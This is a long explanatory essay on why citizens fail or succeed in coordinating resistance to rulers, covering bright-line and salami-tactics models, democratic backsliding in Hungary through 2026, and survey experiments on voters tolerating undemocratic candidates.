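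Now suppose the leader gets 48% of the vote in a country so polarised that 40% of potential protesters would march whatever others did, 55% never would, and only 5% care what the others do. Protest turnout will be 40%, and it would be much the same if he had got 52%. He stays in office in both cases, so the 50% rule makes no difference. Little and colleagues find that citizens can enforce an electoral rule only if they are not too polarised. It also helps if the result is a reliable guide to the leader's popularity, since people can then judge what others will conclude from it. A line can therefore be perfectly clear and still have no effect, which is an important qualification to the coordination school's argument.

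The model also fits differences in how leaders leave office. George H. W. Bush and Nicolas Sarkozy left voluntarily after losing, whereas Slobodan Milošević and Eduard Shevardnadze left only after crowds protested against elections they claimed to have won. Where the rule is a focal point, a leader who loses gains nothing by waiting, because staying is sure to bring a huge protest. Where it isn't, the size of the protest is uncertain, so it can make sense to wait and see how many people join.

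Algeria is a harder case. In 1991 an Islamist party won more than twice as many votes as any other in the first round of parliamentary elections, and the army cancelled the second round. In Fearon's theory, a cancelled election is one of the clearest possible signals. Little and colleagues suggest that the first round, although a defeat by any democratic standard, did not show that the government was unpopular enough to fall. That is hard to check, and people did resist the cancellation, in a long civil war.

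Both theories depend on people agreeing about what happened at the polls. Everyone can see when a vote does not take place, but if the ruler pads the count in a few districts, only some people will come across evidence of it. Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential "Achilles' Heel" of his solution. He suggests that election monitors can help by announcing whether the fraud was serious, and Little and colleagues add that a reliable report makes the result easier to interpret. Monitors may also deter some fraud. Fearon cites the political scientist Susan Hyde, who found that in the first round of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, the incumbent did almost 6% worse at polling stations that monitors had visited more or less at random. But monitoring teams can disagree, which leaves citizens no better able to coordinate than before.

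*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) shows that a ruler may even prefer to commit himself to fair elections if organisations in society can observe and announce how discontented people are. The alternative is to provide decent public services without fair elections and still face an occasional revolt.

### A council of the ruler's own supporters

The people who help a ruler win power have a problem like the farmer's. Each of them knows whether the ruler has paid him, but not whether the ruler has cheated the others. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) argues that a ruler can gain by letting his supporters find out whether he has cheated any of them.

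In his model, a leader recruits captains to fight for control of an island and promises them an income if he wins. He will need them again whenever a new challenger arrives, but between battles he can collect the island's revenue without them. This tempts him to stop paying once he has won. The captains can foresee this, so he has to convince them before the battle that he will keep his word.

In Myerson's main numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each rival has 30 captains. A leader who matches that force must pay his captains 75 a year in total and keeps 15. Allowing for the chance that he loses a later battle, this is worth 100 to him. Suppose the captains meet regularly and would all desert him if he cheated any of them, but could not punish him before the next challenger came. He could then cheat and keep the full 90 a year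 until the challenge, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, so nobody would fight for him in the first place. If the captains can depose him as soon as he cheats, cheating is worth nothing to him and they can believe his promises. He must therefore give them a way to depose him before he can win power.

Captains who never talk to each other are even harder to recruit. If the leader cheats one of them, the others won't notice, so none of them can be sure how many will stand beside him in the next battle. In the example, this means the leader can't credibly raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. At a court or council, captains can learn that one of them has been cheated. A courtier's unexpected absence may be enough to show the rest that something is wrong.

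The council protects only the people whose mistreatment would alarm its members, so a ruler can rob the peasants without losing any captain's trust. Myerson thinks that a written constitution can also restrain him if breaking it would seem to his supporters much like cheating one of them, which is more likely if he has regularly promised to obey it. He points out that rulers have sometimes extended such guarantees to more people. English common law began to develop around 1160, when Henry II needed to assure the former supporters of both sides in a civil war that they would be treated equally. But insiders have a reason to keep their group small. If the captains rule together and split the revenue equally, the equilibrium force in Myerson's example falls from 30 to 18, because every new member takes a full share.

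Ivan the Terrible and Stalin are counterexamples, since both terrorised their own courtiers. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his supporters cannot coordinate. He regards such tyrannies as exceptions, in which the early supporters misjudged what their leader would do. He may be right, but this suggests that a council restrains a ruler mainly while the ruler still needs volunteers, because once he can rely on fear, he can stop his supporters from sharing what they know.

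### Law as a shared way to classify conduct

People need almost no judgement to tell whether an election took place on the right day, but most limits on rulers require more. Hadfield and Weingast model people who honestly disagree about what counts as a breach. Two buyers deal repeatedly with a seller, and each has her own private view of what would break their contract. The seller can shrug off a boycott by one buyer but not by both. Each buyer therefore has to guess whether the other would call his latest conduct a breach. (The buyers could equally be citizens and the seller a sovereign.)

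The buyers can coordinate if both rely on the same institution to classify conduct. The institution must give answers that everyone can predict, but it doesn't need a police force. Medieval Iceland had a Law Speaker who could settle doubtful points of law, and ancient Athens largely maintained legal order without a specialised enforcement agency. Hadfield and Weingast work out what predictable answers require by following the reasoning of a buyer deciding whether to boycott.

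A buyer deciding whether to boycott a seller has to know the rules, so they must be public. She needs a single answer from them, so they must be clear and consistent, and someone must have the authority to resolve any doubt. A boycott hurts her now and benefits her later, so the rules must also be stable. No set of rules can cover everything a seller might do, so she must be able to reason from general principles or past cases to a new one, and later rulings must agree with her conclusions. Whoever resolves doubts must be neutral, or she would have to guess at his interests too. He must also hear her evidence and explain his decision in public, so that the other buyer can learn from it.

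A two-term limit for presidents easily meets these requirements. A vague limit, such as a ban on abusing emergency powers, does not, but a court that people on both sides trust may turn it into something like a bright line by ruling on which decrees are abuses. A ruler who chooses the judges may get them to rule his own breaches lawful.

Hadfield and Weingast stress that the system works only if there is very little uncertainty, because each person must be confident about everyone else's reading of the law as well as her own. Small doubts about each person add up, as with Hume's thousand neighbours and their meadow.

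Buyers need a reason to join a boycott even if they agree perfectly about what the rules forbid. Each buyer loses something by boycotting, so the rules must protect the things she cares about often enough to make up for the boycotts she joins on the other's behalf. The rules therefore can't neglect anyone whose help is essential, though they can neglect everyone else, as in Myerson's council.

People can coordinate on an unwritten rule. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, discusses the British monarch's formal power to appoint anyone as prime minister. By convention the monarch must choose a member of Parliament who can command a majority in the House of Commons, and a breach of that convention would be obvious. Ingham is more worried about acts that comply with democratic rules but whose compliance isn't common knowledge. Like the disputed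 levy that split the merchants from the religious minority, such an act leaves citizens less sure of each other's help when a genuine abuse occurs, because each side suspects the other of putting party before democracy.

### The ruler's supporters see the signal too

Soldiers, officials and party members also watch the news and have to guess what everyone else will do. Few want to be the last defender of a government that is about to fall. Tyson and Smith's *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* models a regime's opponents and supporters together. Opponents choose whether to rebel, and supporters choose whether to stand by the regime or desert it. The regime survives if its basic strength plus the support it receives exceeds the rebellion.

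Suppose a regime could withstand 200 rebels alone, and each loyal supporter allows it to withstand one more. It has 280 loyal supporters, so it can withstand up to 480 rebels, and it faces 350. A newspaper then reports that the government can't pay its debts, and the number of rebels rises to 450. The regime would survive if its supporters ignored the report, but they have read it too and expect the regime's opponents to act on it, so 80 of them desert. The regime can now withstand only 400 rebels, so it falls.

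In Tyson and Smith's model, supporters always amplify the effect of public news, even when they have better private information than the opponents. A finance minister may know that a public report is wrong, but he still has to worry about the actions of people who believe it. A ruler therefore can't keep his supporters loyal just by reassuring them in private.

News that the regime is strong, by contrast, keeps opponents at home and supporters loyal. Little and colleagues mention that commentators saw a possible case in Russia in 2012, when Vladimir Putin's unexpectedly strong election result may have slowed a young protest movement. Harsher repression deters opponents directly, and supporters are then more willing to stay loyal because they expect a smaller rebellion.

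Tyson and Smith's model complicates the case for bright lines. The public news in the model is about how strong the regime is, whereas a cancelled election is news about what the ruler has done, and people can read it as a sign of strength or weakness. If they think he cancelled the vote because he feared losing, his opponents will be bolder and his supporters will start to leave. If they think he did it because he already had the army behind him, the news may keep his opponents at home and reassure his supporters. So a breach that everyone sees and condemns may still fail to bring people out against him if it also convinces them that he will win.

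Some of a ruler's supporters may fight even after the public has clearly turned against them. In his 2011 article, Fearon considers a ruling faction that controls the army and would rather fight than accept defeat at the polls. The winners could offer to compensate the faction, but it may not believe the winners would pay once in office. Fearon finds that elections can still be self-enforcing if the party system gives today's losers a chance of winning later, since the faction then has a reason to wait instead of fighting. However, voters then have less control over their politicians, presumably because losing an election is a less severe punishment.

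## Why small steps can escape resistance

In Fearon's model, citizens know when to revolt because the law fixes the date of the election. A ruler who wants to stay in power can hold the vote on time but first change other things, such as who draws the electoral districts and who appoints the judges. These changes don't come with a date on which everyone expects everyone else to act, so he may be able to gradually gain powers that people would never let him take all at once.

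### Salami tactics

This method is usually called "salami tactics", a name that comes from Hungary. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article about how states expand without provoking a major war, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." His version is close to divide and conquer, because he was splitting up his opponents. The phrase now usually means taking a prize in pieces small enough that no single loss is worth a fight.

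Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, thought that a child must have invented the method of advancing by small steps. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The same method works against a country that has promised to defend a border. The country won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers who stray across, so its promise has some threshold below which it doesn't apply, and nobody knows quite where that is. An intruder can try something small, then call it a mistake if he meets resistance or use it as a precedent if he doesn't.

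In the formal model in *Salami Tactics*, a victim state lets a small seizure stand if retaliating would do it more harm than losing the present and future influence it expects retaliation to save. The aggressor therefore wants each seizure to look like the final one. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by the principle of national self-determination, which suggested a natural stopping point.

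Political scientists have found the same pattern in democracies. Bermeo (2016) argues in *On Democratic Backsliding* that piecemeal attacks on independent institutions may provoke only "fragmented resistance." Haggard and Kaufman (2021) argue in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions."

### Ten steps that cost 1 each

Suppose a ruler plans ten steps, and a citizen loses 1 unit from each. If she resists, she loses 3 units but cancels the current step and stops the process. If the ruler took all ten steps at once, she would compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 3 and resist. If he takes them one at a time and she considers only the current one, she compares 1 with 3 and does not resist. She makes the same choice at every step and loses 10 units in total.

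Now suppose she looks ahead, and thinks there is a probability *q* that the other nine steps will follow and otherwise none will. Resisting the first step saves her 1 for certain and 9 with probability *q*, so she resists if

1 + 9*q* > 3, or *q* > 2/9.

She doesn't have to be very suspicious. A 25% chance that the ruler means to go all the way is enough.

The calculation changes if she waits, because she has less left to save.

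| Step she is considering | What she saves if all the later steps would have followed | Probability of the later steps that justifies resisting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | above 0.22 |
| Third | 8 | above 0.29 |
| Fifth | 6 | above 0.40 |
| Seventh | 4 | above 0.67 |
| Eighth | 3 | none is high enough |

Each step probably makes her more certain of the ruler's plans. But by the eighth step, she would lose as much by resisting as she would save, so even certainty wouldn't give her a reason to resist.

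Suppose now that stopping the ruler takes half the population instead of one person, that each person can resist only once, and that everyone is certain all ten steps are coming. If they each pick a step at random, about a tenth of them resist each time and the ruler completes his plan. If they all see the fourth step as the one that matters, they all resist then, and each loses 3 to avoid losing 7. The first step would have been a better choice, but agreeing on any step up to the seventh leaves them better off than understanding the ruler's intentions perfectly without agreeing when to act.

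Foresight therefore gives people a reason to resist but doesn't determine when they should. Someone who suspects that the others are waiting for a worse abuse has good reason to wait too, because she loses 1 if she lets one more step pass and 3 if she resists without them.

Four mechanisms can let a ruler take a series of small steps without being stopped: no step stands out, each step has a lawful form, each step weakens the people who could resist the next, and each step becomes the new baseline. These mechanisms often operate together, but only some depend on people failing to coordinate.

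### No step stands out

Bermeo writes that slow slides towards authoritarianism often lack "the bright spark that ignites an effective call to action." New district boundaries or voter-registration rules are too obscure to draw mass protests. An attack on the courts or the press is easier to explain, but the judges and journalists who object first are easy to dismiss as special interests defending their own jobs.

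Even specialists have trouble identifying the decisive step afterwards. In *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) ask whether Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was an autocrat at the end of his first term in 2007, at the end of his second in 2011, or only when he became president in 2014. Opponents trying to rally people against the end of Turkish democracy would have had to choose one of these moments as it happened.

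Elected leaders attempted fewer sudden seizures of power after the 1990s, as we would expect if sudden seizures are riskier than gradual ones. Bermeo counts five cases in the 1990s of elected leaders who suspended the constitution outright, but finds only one democracy, Niger, where this happened between 2000 and 2013. Public resistance may not explain the decline, however. Bermeo says there is strong evidence that foreign donors reduced the number of coups in general by cutting off aid after the illegal removal of elected governments. Donors also have a coordination problem, and a coup gives them a fairly bright line, which a leader can avoid crossing by weakening his courts through statute instead.

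### Each step has a lawful form

Bermeo points out that a leader engaged in executive aggrandizement can say the people wanted each change, because they freely elected him or voted on the change itself. In 2010 Turkish voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. Established democracies also sometimes change their rules on courts and elections. A critic therefore has to show that a particular change has a sinister purpose, which is much harder than showing that a president has sent tanks to parliament.

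A government with a disciplined majority can also package its changes in omnibus bills. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, describe how these bills combine harmful provisions with harmless or even welcome ones. They argue that uncertainty about whether democracy is in danger makes opposition parties slower to form coalitions. In the terms of the ten-step example, a change's lawful form lowers both each citizen's *q* and her confidence in everyone else's.

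Rival politicians might police lawful abuses if the public can't. Every constitution leaves loopholes, such as freedom to redraw districts in one's own favour. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2022) argue that a governing party may leave these loopholes alone because it fears that its opponents will exploit them once in power. If this mutual restraint breaks down, the law still limits how far each party can go.

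*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which two parties have equal chances of winning each election unless the one in office tilts the rules. Both follow trigger strategies, so once either party tilts the rules, both do so for good. Restraint can last if neither party can tilt the rules very far and both can tilt them to a similar extent.

An example shows why similarity matters. Suppose a governing party that tilts the rules wins re-election 80% of the time instead of 50%. If both parties can do this, each still governs half the time in the long run, but a party that loses office waits an average of five elections to return instead of two. A party that dreads such a wait has a reason to leave the rules alone. Now suppose the second party can raise its own chance of re-election only to 60%. If both tilt the rules, the first party governs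 two thirds of the time, so it comes out ahead even though the second party's retaliation was supposed to deter it.

Helmke, Kroeger and Paine think this has happened in the United States. The University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* summarises their reasoning about gerrymandering, the drawing of districts for partisan advantage. Mapmakers can easily pack city voters, who are now mostly Democrats, into a few lopsided districts. The same rules helped either party less when both had urban and rural supporters. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, add that a bias in one institution can spread to others. For instance, the Senate, which gives small states extra weight, confirms federal judges.

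Democrats have nevertheless managed to retaliate. After Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map in 2025, California's voters approved a new map that favoured Democrats. But the prospect of retaliation had not deterred Texas Republicans from redrawing theirs.

### Each step weakens those who could resist the next

Free elections depend on a free press and independent courts, and the courts depend on governments that voters can remove. Haggard and Kaufman argue in *Backsliding* that an attack on any of these makes the next attack easier. In Turkey, a 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges. Bermeo reports that within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Anyone who then challenged a government decision in court was less likely to find a judge willing to rule against it.

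This shortens the time people have to act. In the ten-step example, resisting could still be worthwhile at the seventh step. Suppose the cost of resisting instead starts at 3 and rises by 0.5 with every step. At the fifth step, resisting costs 5 and saves at most 6, so a citizen needs to be more than 80% sure that the rest will follow. At the sixth step, it costs 5.5 and saves at most 5, so it is no longer worthwhile.

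Failed resistance can speed up the process, as it did in Venezuela. Haggard and Kaufman describe how opponents of Hugo Chávez, who was elected president in 1998, answered his early moves with huge street protests and general strikes. In 2002 a coalition of opposition leaders and senior officers briefly detained him. Their civilian leader, Pedro Carmona, then announced that he would scrap the constitution and dissolve the legislature, and support for the takeover collapsed. Chávez purged the army. When workers shut down the state oil company soon afterwards, he dismissed 19,000 of them. In 2004 he survived a recall vote, and his majority in congress enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with loyalists.

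Chávez's opponents easily got people into the streets. Their mistake in 2002 was to cross a brighter line than any he had crossed, which let him pose as the defender of democracy. Their later defeats are harder to blame on poor coordination, because he also had rising oil revenue to spend before the recall vote. A ruler who removes his opponents one by one would be dangerous even if people always agreed on when to resist, so a long slide into autocracy is not in itself evidence for the coordination school.

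### Each step becomes the new baseline

People tend to judge a change against how things were just before it. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that this makes small abuses seem normal once they have happened. A citizen who has got used to four steps sees the fifth as a loss of 1, although she has lost 5 since the ruler began.

*Executive absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) shows that the baseline can move even against someone with perfect memory who calculates perfectly. The model has one president and one court. The president's authority over a policy area is a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). In each round she claims a level of authority, and the court either upholds the claim or strikes it down. If the court upholds it, she keeps that much authority permanently. If the court strikes it down, her authority stays forever at the last level the court approved.

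The court prefers a certain level of presidential authority in ordinary times, and an emergency such as a war can raise that level. In each round, the court's loss is the square of the gap between the president's authority and the level the court prefers at that moment.

Suppose the court prefers 0.2 in ordinary times, and the president already has 0.5 and claims 0.51. The extra 0.01 raises the court's loss only from 0.09 to about 0.096. If the court refuses, it fixes her authority at 0.5 even for a future emergency in which it would badly want her to have more. If it agrees, it can still refuse the next claim. So it agrees if the claim is small enough. In the next round, refusing would leave her authority at 0.51, and the court faces the same choice again. A claim to complete authority would be harder to accept because it would raise the court's loss at once from 0.09 to 0.64.

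Howell and colleagues prove that some small claim succeeds in all circumstances, and that in every equilibrium the president's authority eventually approaches 1. The court foresees this and still doesn't stop it. Because there is only one court, a failure to coordinate can't explain the result.

The model's weakest assumption is that the worst emergency, though it can be extremely rare, is so bad that the court would give the president complete authority forever rather than face it with her present powers. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.9, the emergency would have to raise the court's preferred level by 5.5, on a scale where complete authority is 1. A court that could not imagine an emergency that bad might refuse much earlier. Real courts can also overrule their own precedents, and legislatures can grant emergency powers that expire. Either would let the president deal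 with a war without keeping her wartime powers in peacetime.

Howell and colleagues relax two of their other assumptions. Their result still holds if the president can follow a refused claim with a smaller one, but not with one as large or larger. It can fail if she is likely to lose office soon, because she then hesitates to create powers that her opponent will inherit. A similar fear restrains the parties in Helmke, Kroeger and Paine's model.

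The president in this model never makes a claim that the court would strike down. Citizens who rely on a court to tell them when a ruler has gone too far, as they do in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, would therefore keep waiting for a ruling against her while her powers grew.

### What a clear line gives away

If small steps succeed because no step stands out, people can choose one in advance and announce that they will resist it, though the ruler will then also know how far he can go. If everyone agrees to resist the fifth of ten steps, he can safely take the first four.

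A ruler who doesn't know which step will trigger resistance may take fewer steps. Suppose that staying in office is worth 10 to him, that each step adds 1, and that he loses everything if he meets united resistance. If he knows that people will resist the fifth step, he takes four and ends up with 14. If he thinks they are equally likely to start resisting at any of ten steps, taking the first gives him a 90% chance of 11. That is worth 9.9, less than the 10 he already has. Taking more steps is worth even less, so he takes none.

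Schelling argues that a country that cannot define its commitments exactly may benefit from a reputation for occasionally reacting when it didn't have to. If it can't set reliable trip-wires, he writes, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may serve some of the same purpose.

A government can wait until an incident happens to decide whether to fight over it, but a million citizens each need to know beforehand which acts the others will resist. They can't keep that line secret from the ruler, because anything publicized widely enough to be common knowledge among them will reach him too. They have to accept that he will go right up to the line, but they can limit the damage by choosing one he would reach before doing much harm.

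Drawing the line early can also block reforms that voters want. Grillo and colleagues discuss a model by Chiopris and co-authors in which voters set a limit on institutional reform because some leaders want power for its own sake. In one equilibrium, both these leaders and harmless ones propose the largest reform that voters will tolerate, so the limit doesn't help voters tell them apart. In another, voters set the limit low enough to distinguish them, but this also prevents some reforms that voters would have liked.

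### Hungary since 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won 53% of the vote and just over two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. Two thirds was enough to change the constitution, so Orbán could do almost anything lawfully.

| Date | Step | Who resisted, and what happened |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2010 | Parliament lets the governing parties nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's consent, then stops the Constitutional Court from reviewing most tax and budget laws | The court had struck down a retroactive tax, and the opposition objected. Both changes stood. |
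| December 2010 | A media law creates a powerful regulator, whose members Fidesz chooses | Journalists and thousands of protesters. The European Commission obtained some amendments. |
| April 2011 | A new constitution passes with only the governing parties' votes | The Socialists and Greens boycotted the vote, and tens of thousands marched in January 2012. It stood. |
| December 2011 | A new electoral law redraws every district | Green politicians chained themselves up outside parliament, and police removed them. |
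| January 2012 | Judges must retire at 62 instead of 70 | The EU's highest court ruled against Hungary in November, but few of the judges recovered their senior posts. |
| October 2014 | The government proposes a tax on internet use | Tens of thousands marched. Orbán dropped the tax within days. |
| April 2017 | A law threatens the Central European University | Tens of thousands marched. The university moved most of its teaching to Vienna. |
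| March 2020 | Parliament lets the government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date | Opposition parties voted against it. Parliament ended this arrangement in June but made similar powers available for later use. |
| March 2025 | Parliament allows police to ban Pride marches | More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June despite a ban. |

The internet tax fits the coordination explanation best. After protests began, the government offered to cap it at about three dollars a month for each household, so most people stood to lose far less from it than from a weaker Constitutional Court. But almost everyone with an internet connection could see that they faced the same charge and that others would resent it. The change to judges' retirement age directly affected only a few hundred people, and the government could present it as an ordinary pension reform.

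Still, large crowds also turned out over the constitution and the university, and they got very little. Orbán could give up the tax without losing any power, which may explain his retreat better than the size of the marches. The protests also look much like the fragmented resistance Bermeo describes. Journalists led one and academics another, and no step brought everyone out together for long.

In Hungary, small steps added up. Haggard and Kaufman cite expert ratings from V-Dem, a project that measures democracy, on a scale from roughly 0 to 4. Between 2010 and 2018, Hungary's score for the autonomy of its election authority fell from 3.1 to 2.1. The score for the independence of its highest court fell less, from 2.7 to 2.1 by 2019. Their book, published in January 2021 with data up to 2019, classed Hungary as a weakened democracy. In a blog post that March, Haggard and Kaufman wrote that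 it had "probably crossed the line into authoritarianism," citing the emergency powers. The pandemic may justify the change, but their "probably" suggests that even specialists found the line hard to see.

Fidesz also won two thirds of the seats in each of the 2014, 2018 and 2022 elections. The election rules it had written helped, and in 2014 about 45% of the vote was enough. But millions of Hungarians chose Fidesz freely, and a theory about people who want to resist but can't coordinate does not explain their votes.

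Elections still gave the opposition a fixed date and a simple action to coordinate around. Riedl and colleagues note that the opposition won Budapest in 2019 and that a new party did well in the 2024 European elections. That party was Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Riedl and colleagues suggest that an opposition may need new faces, because leaders like Orbán justify their own abuses by pointing to those of earlier governments. In April 2026 Tisza defeated Fidesz, and Orbán conceded. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, its victory magnified by the same electoral system that had benefited Orbán.

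The result supports Bermeo's view that a gradual slide is easier to recover from than a coup, because power "can be clawed back" while some electoral competition survives. ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, an interview with the political scientist Javier Corrales, likewise mentions Hungary among the countries whose experience suggests that oppositions can recover if they overcome their divisions and mobilise new voters.

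It is weaker evidence that Hungarians had finally agreed on a line. Magyar campaigned heavily on corruption, the economy and hospitals, and people could vote for him without deciding which of Orbán's laws had gone too far. This is much closer to Fearon's theory, in which citizens punish bad government at the polls. Orbán had spent sixteen years making himself harder to beat, but he had never cancelled an election, and he left office after losing one.

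## Rival explanations: people accept the breach, or cannot recognise it

Hungarians could have voted Orbán out in 2014, 2018 or 2022 without joining a march or risking arrest. When several opposition parties compete, as they did in 2014 and 2018, a voter who wants the leader gone has to guess how others will vote. When he has only one serious rival, she can vote for that rival whatever she expects others to do. In 2022 the main opposition parties ran together, and Orbán's party, Fidesz, still won easily.

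A leader's small steps can succeed even when everyone knows exactly what everyone else will do, if people accept each breach or don't recognise it as one.

### Trading fair elections for policy

Svolik's *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (2017; final version published in 2020) models an election between an incumbent who can rig it and a challenger who can't. All voters dislike rigging equally. Rigging adds *r* to the incumbent's lead, so *r* = 0.1 gives him ten extra percentage points. If he rigs the election and wins, each voter loses *r*².

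Suppose a voter values the incumbent's policies 0.25 more than the challenger's. She will vote for him as long as *r*² is below 0.25, so she tolerates rigging up to *r* = 0.5. A voter who prefers his policies by only 0.04 tolerates rigging up to 0.2, and one who likes both candidates' policies equally tolerates none.

The incumbent has to work out how many supporters he would lose by rigging. Suppose voters' views are spread evenly from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right, with the challenger at −0.25 and the incumbent at 0.25. By Svolik's formulas, the incumbent does best with *r* = 0.25, which adds 25 points to his lead through rigging. He loses 12.5 of those points because the supporters nearest the centre, about 6% of all voters, switch to the challenger. He can then expect to win by 12.5 points instead of tying.

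If half of the voters move to the two extremes, the incumbent's best level of rigging doubles to 0.5 and his expected lead doubles to 25 points, although voters dislike rigging as much as before. This is because more of them now have too much to lose from the other side winning to desert him. Centrists have the opposite effect. If about 15% of voters stood exactly midway between the candidates, with the rest spread evenly, all of those centrists would desert the incumbent if he rigged the election at all, so he would do best not to rig it.

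A bright line would add nothing here, because everyone can already see the rigging and agrees that it is wrong. Svolik's partisans resemble group B in Weingast's game, which stays quiet because the ruler pays it. But B might defend A for fear of becoming the next victim, whereas Svolik's voters consider only the coming election.

Svolik tested whether people make this trade in a nationally representative survey of Venezuelans in late 2016. Respondents chose between two invented presidential candidates, a left-wing one who wanted to expand the Bolivarian missions, which are social programmes, and a right-wing one who wanted to close them. Each candidate either promised to appoint impartial members to the heavily partisan Supreme Court and Electoral Commission or proposed to leave both bodies as they were. The right-wing candidate got about 42% of the vote when both candidates promised impartial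 members, about 59% when only the right-wing candidate did, and about 29% when only the left-wing candidate did.

So Venezuelans did care about fair institutions, and a candidate who left them partisan would have had to gain about nine points unfairly to make up the loss. Those who switched were mostly moderates. Support among respondents furthest to the left barely changed, although Svolik points out that so few of them backed the right-wing candidate in the first place that it could not have fallen much.

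### What American voters would give up

Americans have told pollsters for decades that they support democracy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested what they would give up for it. In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each saw 16 pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and chose one from each pair. Graham and Svolik assigned the candidates' party, policies and personal details at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position. In others, both candidates' profiles included something harmless instead, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

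An undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 points. In pairs with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points. Some positions cost more than others:

| What the candidate said or supported | Share of the vote lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The governor should prosecute journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing their sources | 16.1 |
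| The governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party appointed | 14.1 |
| New district boundaries that give the candidate's party two extra seats | 10.6 |
| The governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators don't cooperate | 10.5 |
| The governor should ban rallies by a far-left or far-right group | 10.2 |

Respondents punished candidates more severely for adultery and tax offences than for undemocratic positions. They were also reluctant to cross party lines. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1% chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate held an undemocratic position. When their own candidate held one, 54.8% still did, so the position lost the candidate only about one in eight of the party's supporters.

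Ignorance is a poor explanation for this leniency. One to three weeks earlier, Graham and Svolik had asked the same people to rate various political practices, and the vast majority rated the practices in question undemocratic. The results barely changed when they adjusted for how undemocratic each respondent considered each practice.

A loss of 3.5 points would decide a close race, since the rival gains what the candidate loses, but a politician in a safe seat could ignore it. Svolik argues that experiments like these may even understate the problem, because people who won't tell an interviewer that they would vote against an undemocratic candidate are unlikely to face the police. That seems right for mild breaches. But the respondents were judging a state legislator with a single bad position, and they might react differently to a president about to abolish elections.

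Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. This wasn't a grab for power, but it was a clear and very public offence, and the state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare their shift since the previous election with that of people who voted on the day. Election-day voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and the assault made no visible difference to the vote in the most partisan ones. He won by 50.2% to 44.1%.

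Jacob points out in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* that disapproval of undemocratic conduct protects democracy only if voters are also willing to withdraw their support at the next election. Graham and Svolik found that Americans punished their own party's undemocratic candidates only about half as severely as the other party's. But this double standard may not be universal. *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* reports a three-wave survey of Poles, conducted before and after the Law and Justice party (PiS) lost power to a more liberal coalition. Respondents punished illiberal candidates throughout, and the change of government made no significant difference, even among people who strongly disliked the other side.

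People may also mean different things by democracy. *Democracy I Like*, a study of Germany and Poland, finds that such differences explain much of the variation in how respondents reacted to undemocratic acts. *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* also links Poles' political choices to their different understandings of democracy. A voter who thinks an elected majority should be free to overrule judges gives up nothing when her party does it, so her choice may not be a trade at all.

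Researchers also disagree about how much polarisation explains. In *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, Druckman accepts that hostility between the parties' supporters has probably made American democracy work less well, but wants researchers to consider a wider range of causes among politicians as well as citizens. Svolik said in Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026) that he still thinks researchers are "badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy.

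### Keeping a leader who is digging in

Svolik's voters decide one election at a time, but looking ahead would not necessarily make them behave better. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in which voters look ahead and may still keep a leader who is making himself impossible to remove. These voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when a better one comes along.

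In a simplified example that measures policy as the model does, the voters' ideal policy is 0, and a policy at a distance *d* from it lowers their payoff by *d*² each term. The leader's policy is at 0.3, which lowers their payoff by 0.09. Today's challenger is an extremist at −1, who would lower it by 1. The example also assumes that if the voters keep the leader now, they can never remove him.

Throwing the leader out would cost the voters an extra 0.91 this term. At best, they would then have a perfect leader in every later term, saving them 0.09 each time, which is worth 0.81 today with a discount factor of 0.9. So they keep him, even though they know what he is doing. If his policy were at 0.5, throwing him out would cost them 0.75 now and could save them up to 2.25, so their decision would depend on how likely a good challenger was to appear. These voters let the leader continue even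 though they consider the whole future, unlike the citizen in the ten-step example, who lost everything by judging each step separately.

Luo and Przeworski find that very unpopular leaders are dangerous too, because rigging is their only hope of staying in office. Voters expect this and turn against such a leader even when the challenger is worse, which gives him still more reason to rig.

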